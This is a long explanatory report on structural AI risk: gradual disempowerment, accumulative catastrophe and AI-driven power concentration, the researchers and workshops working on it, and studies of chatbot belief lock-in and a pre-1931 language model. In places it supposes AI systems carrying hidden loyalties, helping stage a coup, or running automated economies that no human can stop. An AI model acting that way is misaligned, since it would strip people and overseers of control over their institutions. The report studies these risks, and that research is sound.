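# Who studies structural AI risk, and who pays for it: researchers, organizations and funders

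## What is structural AI risk, and who counts as working on it?

Structural AI risk is the danger that artificial intelligence (AI) harms people by changing the incentives and the balance of power in a society, even if every system works as designed and nobody abuses one. Two more familiar risks are accidents, in which an AI system behaves in a way its makers did not intend, and misuse, in which somebody uses a working system to do harm. Academics, nonprofits, teams inside AI companies and government bodies all study structural risk, but they use several names for it and disagree about what it covers.

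The term "structural risk" goes back to *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an essay by the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019). They objected that talk of accidents and misuse considers only the last step in a causal chain, the system that failed or the person who abused it, and so limits remedies to better engineering and punishment for culprits. They proposed asking whether the danger would go away if a careful engineer replaced the careless one, or a decent user replaced the malicious one. If it would stay about the same, the cause lies in the situation. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set off the slide. Their historical example is the European railway system of 1914. On one disputed reading, its interlocking schedules pushed governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilization, even though the trains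 ran as intended.

Job applications are a more everyday example. Suppose some applicants start using AI to send out hundreds of tailored letters. Employers cannot read them all, so they buy software to screen them, and an applicant who still writes one careful letter by hand is now less likely to have it read by a person. This happens even though the software works and nobody has cheated, and no single applicant or employer can reverse it by behaving better.

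Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that AI and the structure around it affect each other. AI can change the structure. If it helps one state track another's missiles and submarines, the second state may feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, which would raise the risk of nuclear war even if no AI system took part in the fighting. Structure can also change how people build AI. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed somebody. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, although commentators had initially blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

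The Uber case also shows a problem with the definition, because it was an accident that had structural causes. Most real harms probably involve a similar mix of carelessness, bad intent and incentives, so it is more useful to ask how structure contributed to any given harm than to treat "structural" as a third category of harm (the essay speaks of a "structural perspective"). But much of social science could claim to share that perspective, and researchers who wanted a subject of their own needed a more specific danger to study.

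### Gradual disempowerment

In January 2025, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) described how structural change alone could end in catastrophe. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people. A government that lives on taxes from its citizens' work, for example, has a selfish reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. This second kind of control is easy to overlook because no society has yet had to do without it.

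AI then removes institutions' need for people. Kulveit and colleagues assume only that AI becomes the more competitive choice for one task after another, including labor, decision-making, art and companionship. Their argument doesn't require a sudden leap in ability or a conspiracy among machines. Managers and officials come under pressure to use fewer people, and those who refuse lose out to those who comply. As institutions depend less on people, people's deliberate control over them weakens too. People without wages have little influence as customers, and a government that lives on taxes from AI profits has little reason to care whether its citizens feel represented. Some institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff did.

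Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses of human influence reinforce one another, so people may struggle to use one institution to repair another, for instance by passing laws that protect human incomes. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, and friendlier laws then bring them more profit. Governments meanwhile gain new tools for influencing culture, which makes it harder for citizens to organize. In their account, people eventually can no longer command resources or affect what happens, perhaps not even enough to secure food and shelter. Even earlier regimes that seized property and murdered their subjects depended on human labor, which gave people some power over them and helped bring them down when they failed to meet basic needs.

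The paper's conclusion conflicts with much of AI safety. Alignment research, the technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend, would not be enough, because every system in the scenario might do what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues add that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

All of this is argument that nobody has tested with measurements. The step most open to challenge is the one from lost wages to lost influence, which Tom Davidson, a co-author of a study of AI-enabled coups, disputes in a set of notes titled *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that people who earn nothing may still own things. If AI systems receive no wages, all income flows to owners of capital, who are human; if AI systems do receive wages, governments can tax them. Davidson accepts that most people could lose their economic power,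 but thinks they would lose it to other people. He finds it hard to see why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would compete so fiercely that they lost control themselves, even as truthful AI advisers warned them of it. He guesses that, if alignment research succeeds, the disempowerment of everyone is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

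The factor of ten is a guess from notes that Davidson calls very rough, but the objection behind it is stronger. The 2025 argument relies mostly on competition, and a handful of governments and companies can bargain with one another in a way that thousands of firms cannot. Davidson does sketch a world where bargaining might fail, with about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs, and customers who gradually adopt beliefs that excuse giving ever more resources to slightly misaligned AI. He also concedes that the paper describes a new way for power to become concentrated without any elite plotting it. Both sides therefore agree that most people could lose power, but disagree about whether those at the top would lose it too.

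### Collapse by accumulation

A year before the 2025 paper, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh divided the risks differently. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative catastrophes. Writers on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity cannot recover, have mostly imagined decisive catastrophes, which are abrupt and typically caused by a superintelligent system. The standard example is an AI that is asked to make paperclips and takes over the world's resources to make more of them. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms weaken a society's ability to recover, until a shock it could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.

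The two differ in cause as well as speed. A single superintelligent system affects every institution at once, and each resource it gains makes it harder to stop. Accumulation involves many ordinary AI systems, each disrupting its own cluster of institutions. These disruptions amplify one another, but partial recoveries along the way may make the trend hard to see for the people living through it.

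Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, criminals break into household devices, citizens censor themselves because they are under surveillance, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Then a cyberattack that a more resilient world might have withstood cuts the power across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer believe any official source, governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

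Civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity, but Kasirzadeh argues that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. This supports the claim that a collapse would be global. It gives much less support to the claim that a collapse would be permanent, which is what would make it existential. Kasirzadeh also allows for a weaker reading, in which accumulation leads to catastrophe without threatening humanity's whole future, and the evidence fits that reading better.

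Accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment overlap but are not the same. The 2040 scenario contains plenty of deliberate misuse, but it is structural because of how the harms combine. Accumulative risk also requires a breakdown, whereas gradual disempowerment could happen while the economy boomed throughout and depended less on people each year.

### Power concentration and the EU's "systemic risk"

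Stead and Hobbs (2026), in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define an extreme case by three conditions: AI lets one actor or a small group acquire power, they use it to disempower the majority, and the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. Other writers call this last condition lock-in. Those who gain power may seize it, for instance by staging a coup with loyal military AI, or may simply own the right assets as human labor loses its value.

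The second route is where the term overlaps with gradual disempowerment. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, describes the two as "highly overlapping" but distinguishes them at the extremes. Power concentration always leaves some people in control, and they may gain it suddenly and deliberately, whereas gradual disempowerment can shift influence to AI systems until no human has any. The distinction affects what people work on. Someone worried about coups might audit military AI for hidden loyalties, but that wouldn't help citizens whose government has legally and openly stopped needing them.

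In EU law, "systemic risk" has a different meaning from structural risk. The EU's AI Act ties the term to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" (*Article 3*, as reproduced by the European Commission), meaning the most advanced models that can do many different tasks. Under *Article 51*, regulators presume that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The definition does cover harm to "society as a whole", and the code of practice that model providers can sign mentions harm to democratic processes. But according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the risks to which the code gives particular attention include chemical and biological weapons, loss of control and offensive hacking. A company can test a single model for such dangerous abilities before releasing it, but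 testing a single model would not reveal that a country's tax base had moved from wages to AI profits.

In the legal literature, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, criticize EU legislation for at times reducing the source of the risk to what frontier models can do. They think the Digital Services Act, the EU's older law on online platforms, identifies systemic risk better. The word "systemic" can still mislead anyone searching the literature, because Kulveit and colleagues also used it, in their subtitle, for almost the opposite idea.

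### Who belongs on the map

Because these terms have no settled meaning, this report needs a rule for deciding who counts as part of the field. The rule is to classify pieces of work, and to classify people only by what they have written or funded.

- **Core** work names structural risk, or a form of it such as gradual disempowerment or accumulative risk, as its subject.
- **Adjacent** work studies one of the mechanisms, such as the falling value of labor or the use of AI to seize a government.
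- **Relevant** work has some other purpose, but a student of structural risk could use its results.

The 2025 paper, which David Duvenaud wrote with five others, is core, and so is any later work of his on the same question. A technical paper on machine learning is not core just because he wrote it.

Economists who study automation are harder to classify. Modeling how workers' share of income changes as machines take over their tasks is adjacent work, because the whole disempowerment argument depends on that mechanism. A study of how much faster call-center staff answer questions with a chatbot is relevant. Research on whether governments would still answer to citizens whose labor they did not need is core, whatever department it comes from.

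AI ethics institutes are the hardest case for the rule. AI ethics is research on the harms, fairness and accountability of AI in use, and people on both sides have often treated it as separate from existential risk. Kasirzadeh cites a 2023 CNN interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer who had left Google to speak about existential risk, distinguished his concerns from those of the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". If the accumulative hypothesis is right, Hinton was wrong to separate them this way, because manipulation, surveillance and lost rights are the harms that accumulate. An institute's audit of a biased face-recognition system counts as relevant. Its research on how surveillance silences citizens, or on how a few firms come to control the computers that public services run on, counts as adjacent, and would be core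 if its subject were people's loss of influence over their society.

The rule is biased against the ethics side because it favors terms that a fairly small group of people has developed since 2019. A sociologist who has spent a career studying the same loss of control in other terms may be classed as only adjacent. The classes reflect how directly a piece of work addresses the subject, not its quality.

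Public sources give an incomplete picture of this field because AI companies and governments do research that they never publish, and funders do not disclose every grant. In a guide, 80,000 Hours wrote that as of September 2025 it knew of only one public grant round on AI-enabled power concentration, worth $4 million, and that more money was available privately. It estimated in the same guide that "a few dozen" people were working to reduce that risk, with fewer doing so full time. The total for structural risk as a whole would vary widely depending on whether a professor who spends one day a week on it counts as one person or a fraction of one. Funding totals are also uncertain, because a foundation that pays an organization's general costs may not know how much of the grant went to this subject.

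## How did the community form, and where does it meet?

Until 2025, the people who worried about structural risk had no regular meeting of their own. Most worked in AI governance (the study of how governments and companies should handle AI) or alignment research, and they knew one another mainly through essays and online comments. A workshop series that began in July 2025 now brings some of them together with economists, political scientists and staff from AI companies, but only a handful of people run it.

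### The forerunners

One early group formed at Oxford around Allan Dafoe, who wrote the 2019 essay on structural risk with Remco Zwetsloot. Dafoe directed the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of the university's Future of Humanity Institute, a research center on existential risk. As a scholar of international relations, he was used to explaining wars and arms races by the situations states face, and he took the same approach to AI risk, a subject that computer scientists and philosophers had dominated. In 2021, Dafoe left for the AI company DeepMind and GovAI became an independent nonprofit. The network continued after Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in 2024.

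Paul Christiano, a technical researcher, was working at OpenAI on training AI from human feedback when he posted "What failure looks like" in 2019 on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers. Half of the essay describes people handing decisions to systems that pursue whatever is easy to measure, until human reasoning has little effect on events. Collins (2026), in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, calls it a precursor of the 2025 argument and lists it first. Many of its original readers thought of AI risk as a sudden takeover by one machine, and Christiano had standing among them that a political scientist would probably have lacked.

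Andrew Critch, then at the University of California, Berkeley, and David Krueger, then a doctoral student in Montreal, published a long research agenda in 2020. They thought alignment researchers focused too much on one AI system serving one person, and asked what would happen when many systems served many people with different aims. In 2021 Critch wrote an essay called "What multipolar failure looks like", an obvious reference to Christiano. In its main story, automated companies end up trading mostly with one another, and no human can stop them. Critch later wrote a taxonomy of society-wide AI risks with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Collins refers readers to its category of "diffusion of responsibility", in which so many people help cause a harm that no one in particular is held responsible.

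These people were barely a community in 2021. They read and answered one another's work, but the Oxford group used the term "structural risk", Critch used "multipolar failure", and Christiano had no name for his scenario beyond the title of his post. Someone who found the work of one could easily have missed the others.

### Six authors and a conference paper

The 2025 paper introduced a name that has lasted. Its six authors worked in four countries. Jan Kulveit led the Alignment of Complex Systems group at Charles University in Prague, and Nora Ammann, also a member, worked at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Raymond Douglas was at Telic Research. Deger Turan ran Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and also had ties to the AI Objectives Institute, a nonprofit. Krueger, by then a professor in Montreal, had also contributed to the 2020 work. David Duvenaud, a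 professor of computer science at the University of Toronto, had previously led a team at Anthropic.

None of the six held a post in an economics or political science department, although their argument is largely about economies and states. They have since spent much of their time looking for people who hold such posts.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues posted the paper in January 2025 on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers before peer review. In July they presented an eleven-page version at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest meetings in the field, under the blunter title *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). "Position" refers to a conference track for papers that argue for a view instead of reporting experiments. Acceptance shows that reviewers thought the argument was worth debating, but it isn't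 evidence that the argument is right. The presentation put a claim about politics and economics in front of several thousand engineers.

### Vancouver, July 2025

Duvenaud, Ammann, Douglas and Kulveit held their own one-day workshop alongside the ICML conference in Vancouver on July 14, 2025, according to Schaeffer's *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, and the "equilibria" are the social arrangements that could last once it exists. The University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, where Duvenaud holds a chair, supported the workshop. According to the institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* (2025), the guests came from universities, industry, government, philanthropy and research organizations.

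In *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* (2025), a call for participants, the organizers said they would draw on fields including political theory, economics and history. Their questions for discussion included whether giving every person a loyal AI would be enough to solve global coordination problems, and what evidence could show which way civilization is heading. But nearly all of the nine speakers they had found by then worked on AI or for organizations concerned with its future. The final program of thirteen speakers was somewhat broader, including Morgan MacInnes from political science at Toronto and Kirthana Singh Khurana from law at the University of British Columbia, but it had no academic economist.

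Joe Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, gave the opening keynote. He asked whether anyone with decent values can compete with "locusts", his word for agents that would use every available resource to multiply as fast as possible. The usual answer is that the parties will foresee the harm unlimited competition would do them and make binding agreements in advance to avoid it. According to Schaeffer's notes, Carlsmith thought it "not at all clear" that such agreements would succeed. In the other keynote, Richard Ngo assumed that future beings will differ enormously in power and intelligence. He argued that people should therefore aim for relationships like that of parent and child, in which the stronger party cares for the weaker.

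In the shorter talks, Fazl Barez of Oxford asked which AI capabilities strengthen governments and which strengthen citizens. Tianyi Qiu of Peking University presented empirical work on a feedback loop in which text from language models changes what people write, which may entrench particular beliefs. Jacob Steinhardt, who runs the research lab Transluce, proposed filling the internet with examples of AI systems behaving well, so that later models would learn from them. Khurana compared AI systems to corporations, which also need outside pressure to serve the public. An audience member suggested studying how companies drift from their shareholders' wishes and how people have tried to prevent it.

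Only one pair of talks formed a real argument, and it had roots in the old Oxford network. MacInnes presented joint work with Dafoe on how competition can lead states to treat their citizens worse, and Liam Patell of GovAI gave a direct rebuttal. Schaeffer, a machine-learning researcher, couldn't tell whether MacInnes's talk was "full of platitudes or is clearly wrong". That is one listener's note, but it suggests that the disciplines did not yet understand each other well. The format can't have helped, since most speakers had time to state a thesis but little time to defend it. In the published recordings, the keynotes last 29 and 23 minutes, while ten of the other eleven talks last eight minutes or less.

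In his *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, from August 2025, Duvenaud wrote that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible course of events in which human interests survive AGI. He thought the best plan on offer was "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". He had hoped the workshop would make more people notice that there was "basically no plan or positive vision", but now worried that it would instead make it look as if experts were calmly dealing with the problem.

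That worry seems reasonable to methodical outsiders, who see a university sponsor and a full program and assume the discipline is mature. Duvenaud had no good remedy. He doubted that a conference on whether to panic more would be productive or well attended. He regretted that the organizers hadn't pressed speakers for more precise hypotheses about the future, including implausible ones, partly because the results would have shown outsiders how undeveloped the thinking was.

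### San Diego, December 2025

The organizers, who no longer included Ammann, held another workshop in San Diego on December 3, 2025, the first day of NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference. Duvenaud, Douglas, Kulveit, Stephen Casper and Maria Kostylew signed the invitation, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* (Duvenaud, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). Casper, an AI governance researcher, had spoken in Vancouver. Attendance was free but by invitation only.

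They asked participants to assume that AI will eventually be transformative, changing society about as much as the industrial revolution did, and that people will be able to control or align it. Not all participants believed the second assumption, which sets aside the problem that most AI safety researchers work on. Some expected alignment to be easy and wanted to work on the remaining problems. Others expected it to be hard and hoped that examining the remaining problems would persuade people to halt AGI altogether.

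The draft program listed nine speakers. One was Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, who studies the economics of transformative AI; Vancouver had no university speaker from economics. Four of the nine worked at companies that build AI: Alex Tamkin at Anthropic, Iason Gabriel at Google DeepMind, Beren Millidge at Zyphra and Ivan Vendrov at Midjourney. Vancouver's final program had nobody from such a company. The topics were also closer to that of the 2025 paper. Gabriel's was resisting disempowerment, and Turan's was the concrete mechanisms by which people might slowly lose control.

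Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who had proposed the accumulative view of AI risk, spoke on human power after AGI. She also served on the program committee of the *San Diego Alignment Workshop*, which the nonprofit FAR.AI held in the same city on December 1 and 2. The two events took up three separate days, so people could attend both.

One organizer came away a little more hopeful than Duvenaud had been in the summer, because participants had started to agree on which approaches were useful, even though nobody had good answers yet. The talks had also produced some concrete lessons, such as how enormously expensive a basic income for everyone on Earth would be. Another participant thought there had been fairly little specific discussion of economics or politics, mostly because thinking about these questions was nobody's job. Speakers with full-time work elsewhere can sketch an idea for a workshop, but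 few can spend the next year testing it.

### Berkeley, May 2026

The organizers moved their third meeting, on May 23 and 24, 2026, from the machine-learning conferences to Lighthaven, a Berkeley venue that belongs to the team behind LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish. The announcement, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* (2026), listed three themes. One was political economy, including how political systems could adapt once they no longer need people. The other two were what roles AI systems might play in society, including as independent economic actors, and where moral ideas will come from when humans are no longer their only source.

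The ten announced speakers included three of the forerunners. Christiano was to describe "a typical, reasonably-good future", Critch to speak on what he calls "Schelling goodness", and Krueger on the mechanics of pausing AGI. Krueger's topic fits poorly with the organizers' assumption in San Diego, which suggests that they had made room for people who reject it. International politics was also more prominent than before, with talks on statecraft, military instability and the countries that AGI may marginalize. The organizers listed sociology among the disciplines they were bringing together, but the speaker closest to that field seems to have been Michael Muthukrishna, who studies how cultures evolve.

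There seems to be no public summary of the Berkeley meeting, so comparisons between the three events rest partly on draft programs, which can change. In August 2025, for example, Duvenaud expected the physicist Max Tegmark in San Diego, but Tegmark was not on the program in October. The organizers don't appear to have announced a fourth meeting.

The three programs list 32 speaking slots, filled by 31 different people. Only Anna Yelizarova of the Windfall Trust, a nonprofit that works on how to share the wealth from AI, appears twice. The organizers have clearly reached a wide range of people, but it is less clear whether those people keep working on the subject, because the continuity between meetings comes almost entirely from the organizers and their co-authors. Four of the paper's six authors ran the Vancouver meeting, Turan was on the program in San Diego, and Krueger was on the one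 in Berkeley.

The phrase "post-AGI" is spreading to meetings with other purposes. P-AGI's *Post-AGI Science and Society Workshop*, held in Rio de Janeiro on April 26, 2026, was about which scientific research would stay relevant once machines can do much of it. The Foresight Institute's *After AGI*, a workshop in Seoul beside ICML 2026, started from the hopeful visions of AI company leaders and focused on how to spread the benefits. Both workshops are at most relevant to structural risk, not dedicated to it, so counting events with "AGI" in the title would overestimate the size of the field.

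### How newcomers get in

Many people first learn about the subject in a general course on AI safety. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that teaches such courses online, covers it in weekly group discussions and has published a summary of the 2025 paper. Jason Collins, who writes about behavioral economics, took BlueDot's AGI Strategy course in 2026 and came away with a reading list.

Collins had previously argued for giving more decisions to algorithms, since research going back to the 1950s shows that statistical prediction beats human judgment in some domains. He still wants those benefits, but now worries about how far competition will push the process. His reading list adds decades of research on automation to the usual AI safety texts. One study, from 1999, found that people with an imperfect decision aid did worse than people with none. Another, from 1983, explains why operators lose the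 skills they need in an emergency if machines do all their routine work. The workshop organizers had hoped for this kind of contribution from other disciplines, and Collins made it after taking an introductory course.

The same list shows that there are few organizations to join. Collins names four "working on (or at least noting)" gradual disempowerment. Two of them, the AI Objectives Institute and Kulveit's group in Prague, have direct ties to the 2025 paper. For the other two, Collins quotes only a general warning that people may come to depend on AI.

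Research fellowships give people more time in the field than workshops do. GovAI has for years paid fellows to spend about three months on a question in AI governance, which can be about structural risk. PIBBSS, which Ammann helped found, has paired researchers from fields such as biology and philosophy with mentors in AI safety. Neither program specializes in structural risk, so their cohort sizes would be a poor measure of how many people enter this field. The workshops are another way in, since anyone can apply, but they last a day or two and don't pay salaries.

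### The general press

The idea reached people outside research mostly through Duvenaud. In an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he put the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70 to 80%. This is his personal estimate, not the output of a model.

The subject reached a national American broadcaster on October 19, 2026, when CBS News published Shaun Raviv's article *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*. The full headline says the scenario "may be the hardest to stop", and the article's summary quotes a researcher who calls gradual disempowerment "a civilization-scale problem". The headline writer apparently still expected the subject to be new to readers 21 months after the paper came out.

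The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that supports news coverage of AI, funds Raviv's fellowship at CBS. In November 2025 the center and FAR.AI held a *Journalism Workshop* on the effects and governance of AGI, where Korinek spoke about two weeks before he was due in San Diego. The CBS article is weak evidence of spontaneous public concern because nonprofits close to the field had been paying for reporters to cover AI and introducing them to the field's experts, though this doesn't make the article less accurate.

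## Which academics study gradual disempowerment itself?

Only a few university researchers study gradual disempowerment itself, and for most of them it is one subject among several. They started from an argument without measurements. A team centered on Peking University and Cambridge has come closest to producing something that evidence could contradict, with a study of whether chatbots narrow what people think about. David Duvenaud in Toronto has helped build a tool that might one day test social forecasts. The others have mostly extended the argument or taken it to new audiences.

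### Prague, and the other authors of the 2025 paper

Jan Kulveit's Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) is part of the Center for Theoretical Study at Charles University in Prague. The center's web page *Natural and artificial intelligence*, from 2025 or earlier, lists four contributors besides Kulveit: Tomáš Gavenčiak, Ada Böhm, Clem von Stengel and Nora Ammann. They study systems that contain both people and AIs, using methods from machine learning, ecology, network theory and other fields. They also use active inference, a theory in which organisms constantly predict their surroundings and act to make the predictions come true.

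The choice of subject fits the 2025 argument. If people can lose influence while every AI obeys its owner, an experiment with one AI and one user won't detect the loss. Kulveit's background is in physics. He also co-founded a project that modeled the COVID-19 pandemic, according to *Jan Kulveit*, a profile from MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. Like an epidemic, the loss of influence grows out of contacts that look harmless one at a time. Epidemiologists have case counts, but nobody has a comparable count of human influence, and the 2025 paper, the group's best-known contribution to the subject, doesn't provide one.

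Raymond Douglas shared first authorship of that paper with Kulveit. He worked at the time for Telic Research, which is not a university, so he is an academic only in a loose sense. David Krueger also belonged to Mila, the Montreal AI institute, in January 2025. He chose pausing AGI as his subject for the Berkeley meeting, which suggests that he now cares more about preventing gradual disempowerment than describing it.

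Douglas, Duvenaud and Atoosa Kasirzadeh also helped write the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that a British government department published. This gives them a way to reach officials, but the report has dozens of contributors, and its publication doesn't mean that governments share the three researchers' worries.

### Can chatbots and their users lock in a belief?

The most developed experiments concern culture. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) asked in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* whether chatbots and their users could persuade each other of a false belief that later evidence cannot dislodge, which they call lock-in. Tianyi Alex Qiu was at Peking University, Zhonghao He at Cambridge, and their two co-authors at Stanford and the University of Washington.

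The suspected feedback loop starts when a company trains a chatbot on what people write and on which answers they prefer. People read the chatbot's answers, and some of them change their minds. The company then trains the next version on what those people write, as if it were fresh evidence of what humans think.

Suppose a hundred hikers each guess the height of a mountain and text their guesses to the same guide, who sends back the average. Each hiker becomes more confident because they treat the average as an independent opinion, even though it includes their own guess. The guide then collects these more confident guesses and becomes more confident too. With every round, everyone's confidence grows much faster than their knowledge of the mountain's height.

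Qiu and He's team turned this into a mathematical model in which one AI and N − 1 people all estimate the same unknown number. At each step, everyone takes a new, imprecise measurement, which justifies a fixed increase in their confidence (meaning precision, the inverse of an estimate's variance). Each person also adds the AI's stated confidence, scaled by a trust level λ₂, and the AI adds each person's stated confidence, scaled by its own trust level λ₁. Confidence that passes from the AI to the people and back is therefore multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

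If that product is below 1, the echo fades and everyone converges on the truth. If it is above 1, borrowed confidence grows exponentially while earned confidence grows only linearly, so early errors outweigh all later measurements and the probability of reaching the truth is zero. In simulations, the group's belief moved toward the right value in 15 runs with the product at 0.9 and settled on a wrong value in all 15 runs at 1.1.

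The threshold looks easy to cross. With a hundred people and one AI, trust only has to be slightly above 0.1 in each direction, so each side takes the other's stated confidence at about a tenth of face value. But nobody has measured these trust levels for a real chatbot, and they probably fall as the audience grows. As Qiu and colleagues point out, a poll of five million people may sway a reader less than a private discussion with five friends. In the basic version of the model, people never talk to one another and never notice that they are hearing their own views again. The theorem proves that a loop of this kind can ruin a group's judgment, but it doesn't establish whether the real loop is strong enough to do so.

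The team then replaced the equations with language models. They had GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, play 100 people whose opening opinions came from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The same model played an authority that read everybody's opinion and broadcast a summary. The four topics included whether population decline is good for future generations and whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her ideals by staying on the US Supreme Court after a second cancer diagnosis.

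A stronger model scored each opinion between 0 and 1, and on all four topics the group ended near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9. On the Ginsburg topic, the agents began in two camps with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were close to 0.9. The result held in eight runs. It is weak evidence about people, because the researchers told the agents how far to trust the authority and never showed them new facts. A small language model told to defer will probably defer more readily than a person would.

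The third and most important part of the study used real conversations. WildChat is a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over about a year, through a website that mirrored ChatGPT. The researchers removed 97,809 conversations that looked automated. They extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the rest and arranged them in a tree from general to specific. Most of their tests used only the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

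They measured diversity by picking random pairs of concepts and finding the smallest branch of the concept tree that contained both. The score is near 1 if, for most pairs, that branch is the whole tree, which means people are writing about very different things, and near 0 if it is a small branch.

They first predicted that diversity would fall over time. The diversity of moral, political and religious concepts fell in GPT-4 conversations but rose in GPT-3.5 conversations, and both trends were statistically significant. Users may have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, but the researchers doubted that this could explain the difference in value-laden topics. The GPT-4 data also has a four-month gap.

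They also predicted that the trend would bend downward on the days when the website switched to a new version of a model, because the new version had learned from newer human data. Most other influences on users change smoothly, so a sudden bend would suggest that the switch caused it. On the main measure, the trend bent downward at all three switches for which they had data. For the last switch, to a GPT-3.5 version, the other measures gave mixed results.

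A bend could also appear because different people started using the site, so the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for who they were, what language they wrote in and how long they had been using the site. Diversity fell on all six measures after version changes, but the fall was statistically significant on only two. The fall on the main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07), and on one other measure it was almost indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.98).

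The results suggest that new versions changed what people typed, but they don't show why. A new version might write in a different style, refuse different requests or be better at different tasks, and any of these could shift what users ask about even if the model had learned nothing from their beliefs. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they "aren't yet certain why there are such drops". They also don't know whether OpenAI trained on these conversations, and assume only that WildChat users resemble ChatGPT users in general.

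The measurement also doesn't directly test the hypothesis. Lock-in is about false beliefs that resist evidence, whereas the WildChat measure was the range of subjects in people's messages. Somebody can ask a chatbot about fewer political topics without becoming more wrong about any of them. The researchers want randomized experiments, perhaps with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users, and they think AI companies are best placed to run large ones. In their own study, they thanked the Cooperative AI Foundation, the Foresight Institute, a Sony research award and a university program with NVIDIA and Amazon in its name.

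One possible remedy for double-counting is to train models to recognize claims they have already heard. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) tests this idea. Over three rounds, each model received an AI-derived report and up to three simulated people repeating it, with no new evidence. Training models to discount such inherited reports reduced the resulting drift and error by 65 to 77% for one family of models and 79 to 91% for another. The simulated people were a formula that calculated their next level of trust as 60% their current trust and 40% the model's apparent confidence. Changing the AI can therefore weaken the feedback loop, at least in simulation, but nobody knows how much of the real loop depends on the AI.

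### Forecasts from 1930, and an index that is still missing

A year of chat logs cannot show much about a process that might take decades. Duvenaud has been looking for a way around this limitation. In the August 2025 interview with Wiblin, he described training language models only on text from before some past date, such as 1950, and checking their forecasts against what happened next. If such models forecast well, people could more readily trust a modern model's answer to a question like "what happens to voters' influence if we pass this law?"

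The first product came out in April 2026. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) presented a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), trained on 260 billion tokens, or word fragments, of English text from before 1931. They chose that cutoff because US copyright had expired on everything older. Anthropic and Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, provided funding and computing power.

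So far they have tested surprise, but they have not asked the model to make predictions and then graded them. They took short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events from a *New York Times* feature and calculated how improbable each text was under the model. Surprise increased for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. This is roughly what one would expect, but the measure reflects vocabulary as well as events, so a sentence about television can score as surprising partly because of its wording.

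The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie's answers to casual questions described a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels.

Leaks of later information are a bigger problem for the project than bad predictions. Old books can carry modern introductions, and archives sometimes misdate documents, so talkie contains information about some of Franklin Roosevelt's laws, the United Nations and the division of Germany. If it predicted a divided Germany, nobody could tell whether the prediction came from good reasoning or from leaked text. Levine and colleagues are working on better filters. They also have to deal with bad scans. With the same amount of computing, a model learns only 30% as well from conventional machine transcriptions as from human ones, and 70% as well after simple cleaning. They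 hoped to release a much stronger model in the summer of 2026, but there seems to be no public sign of it yet.

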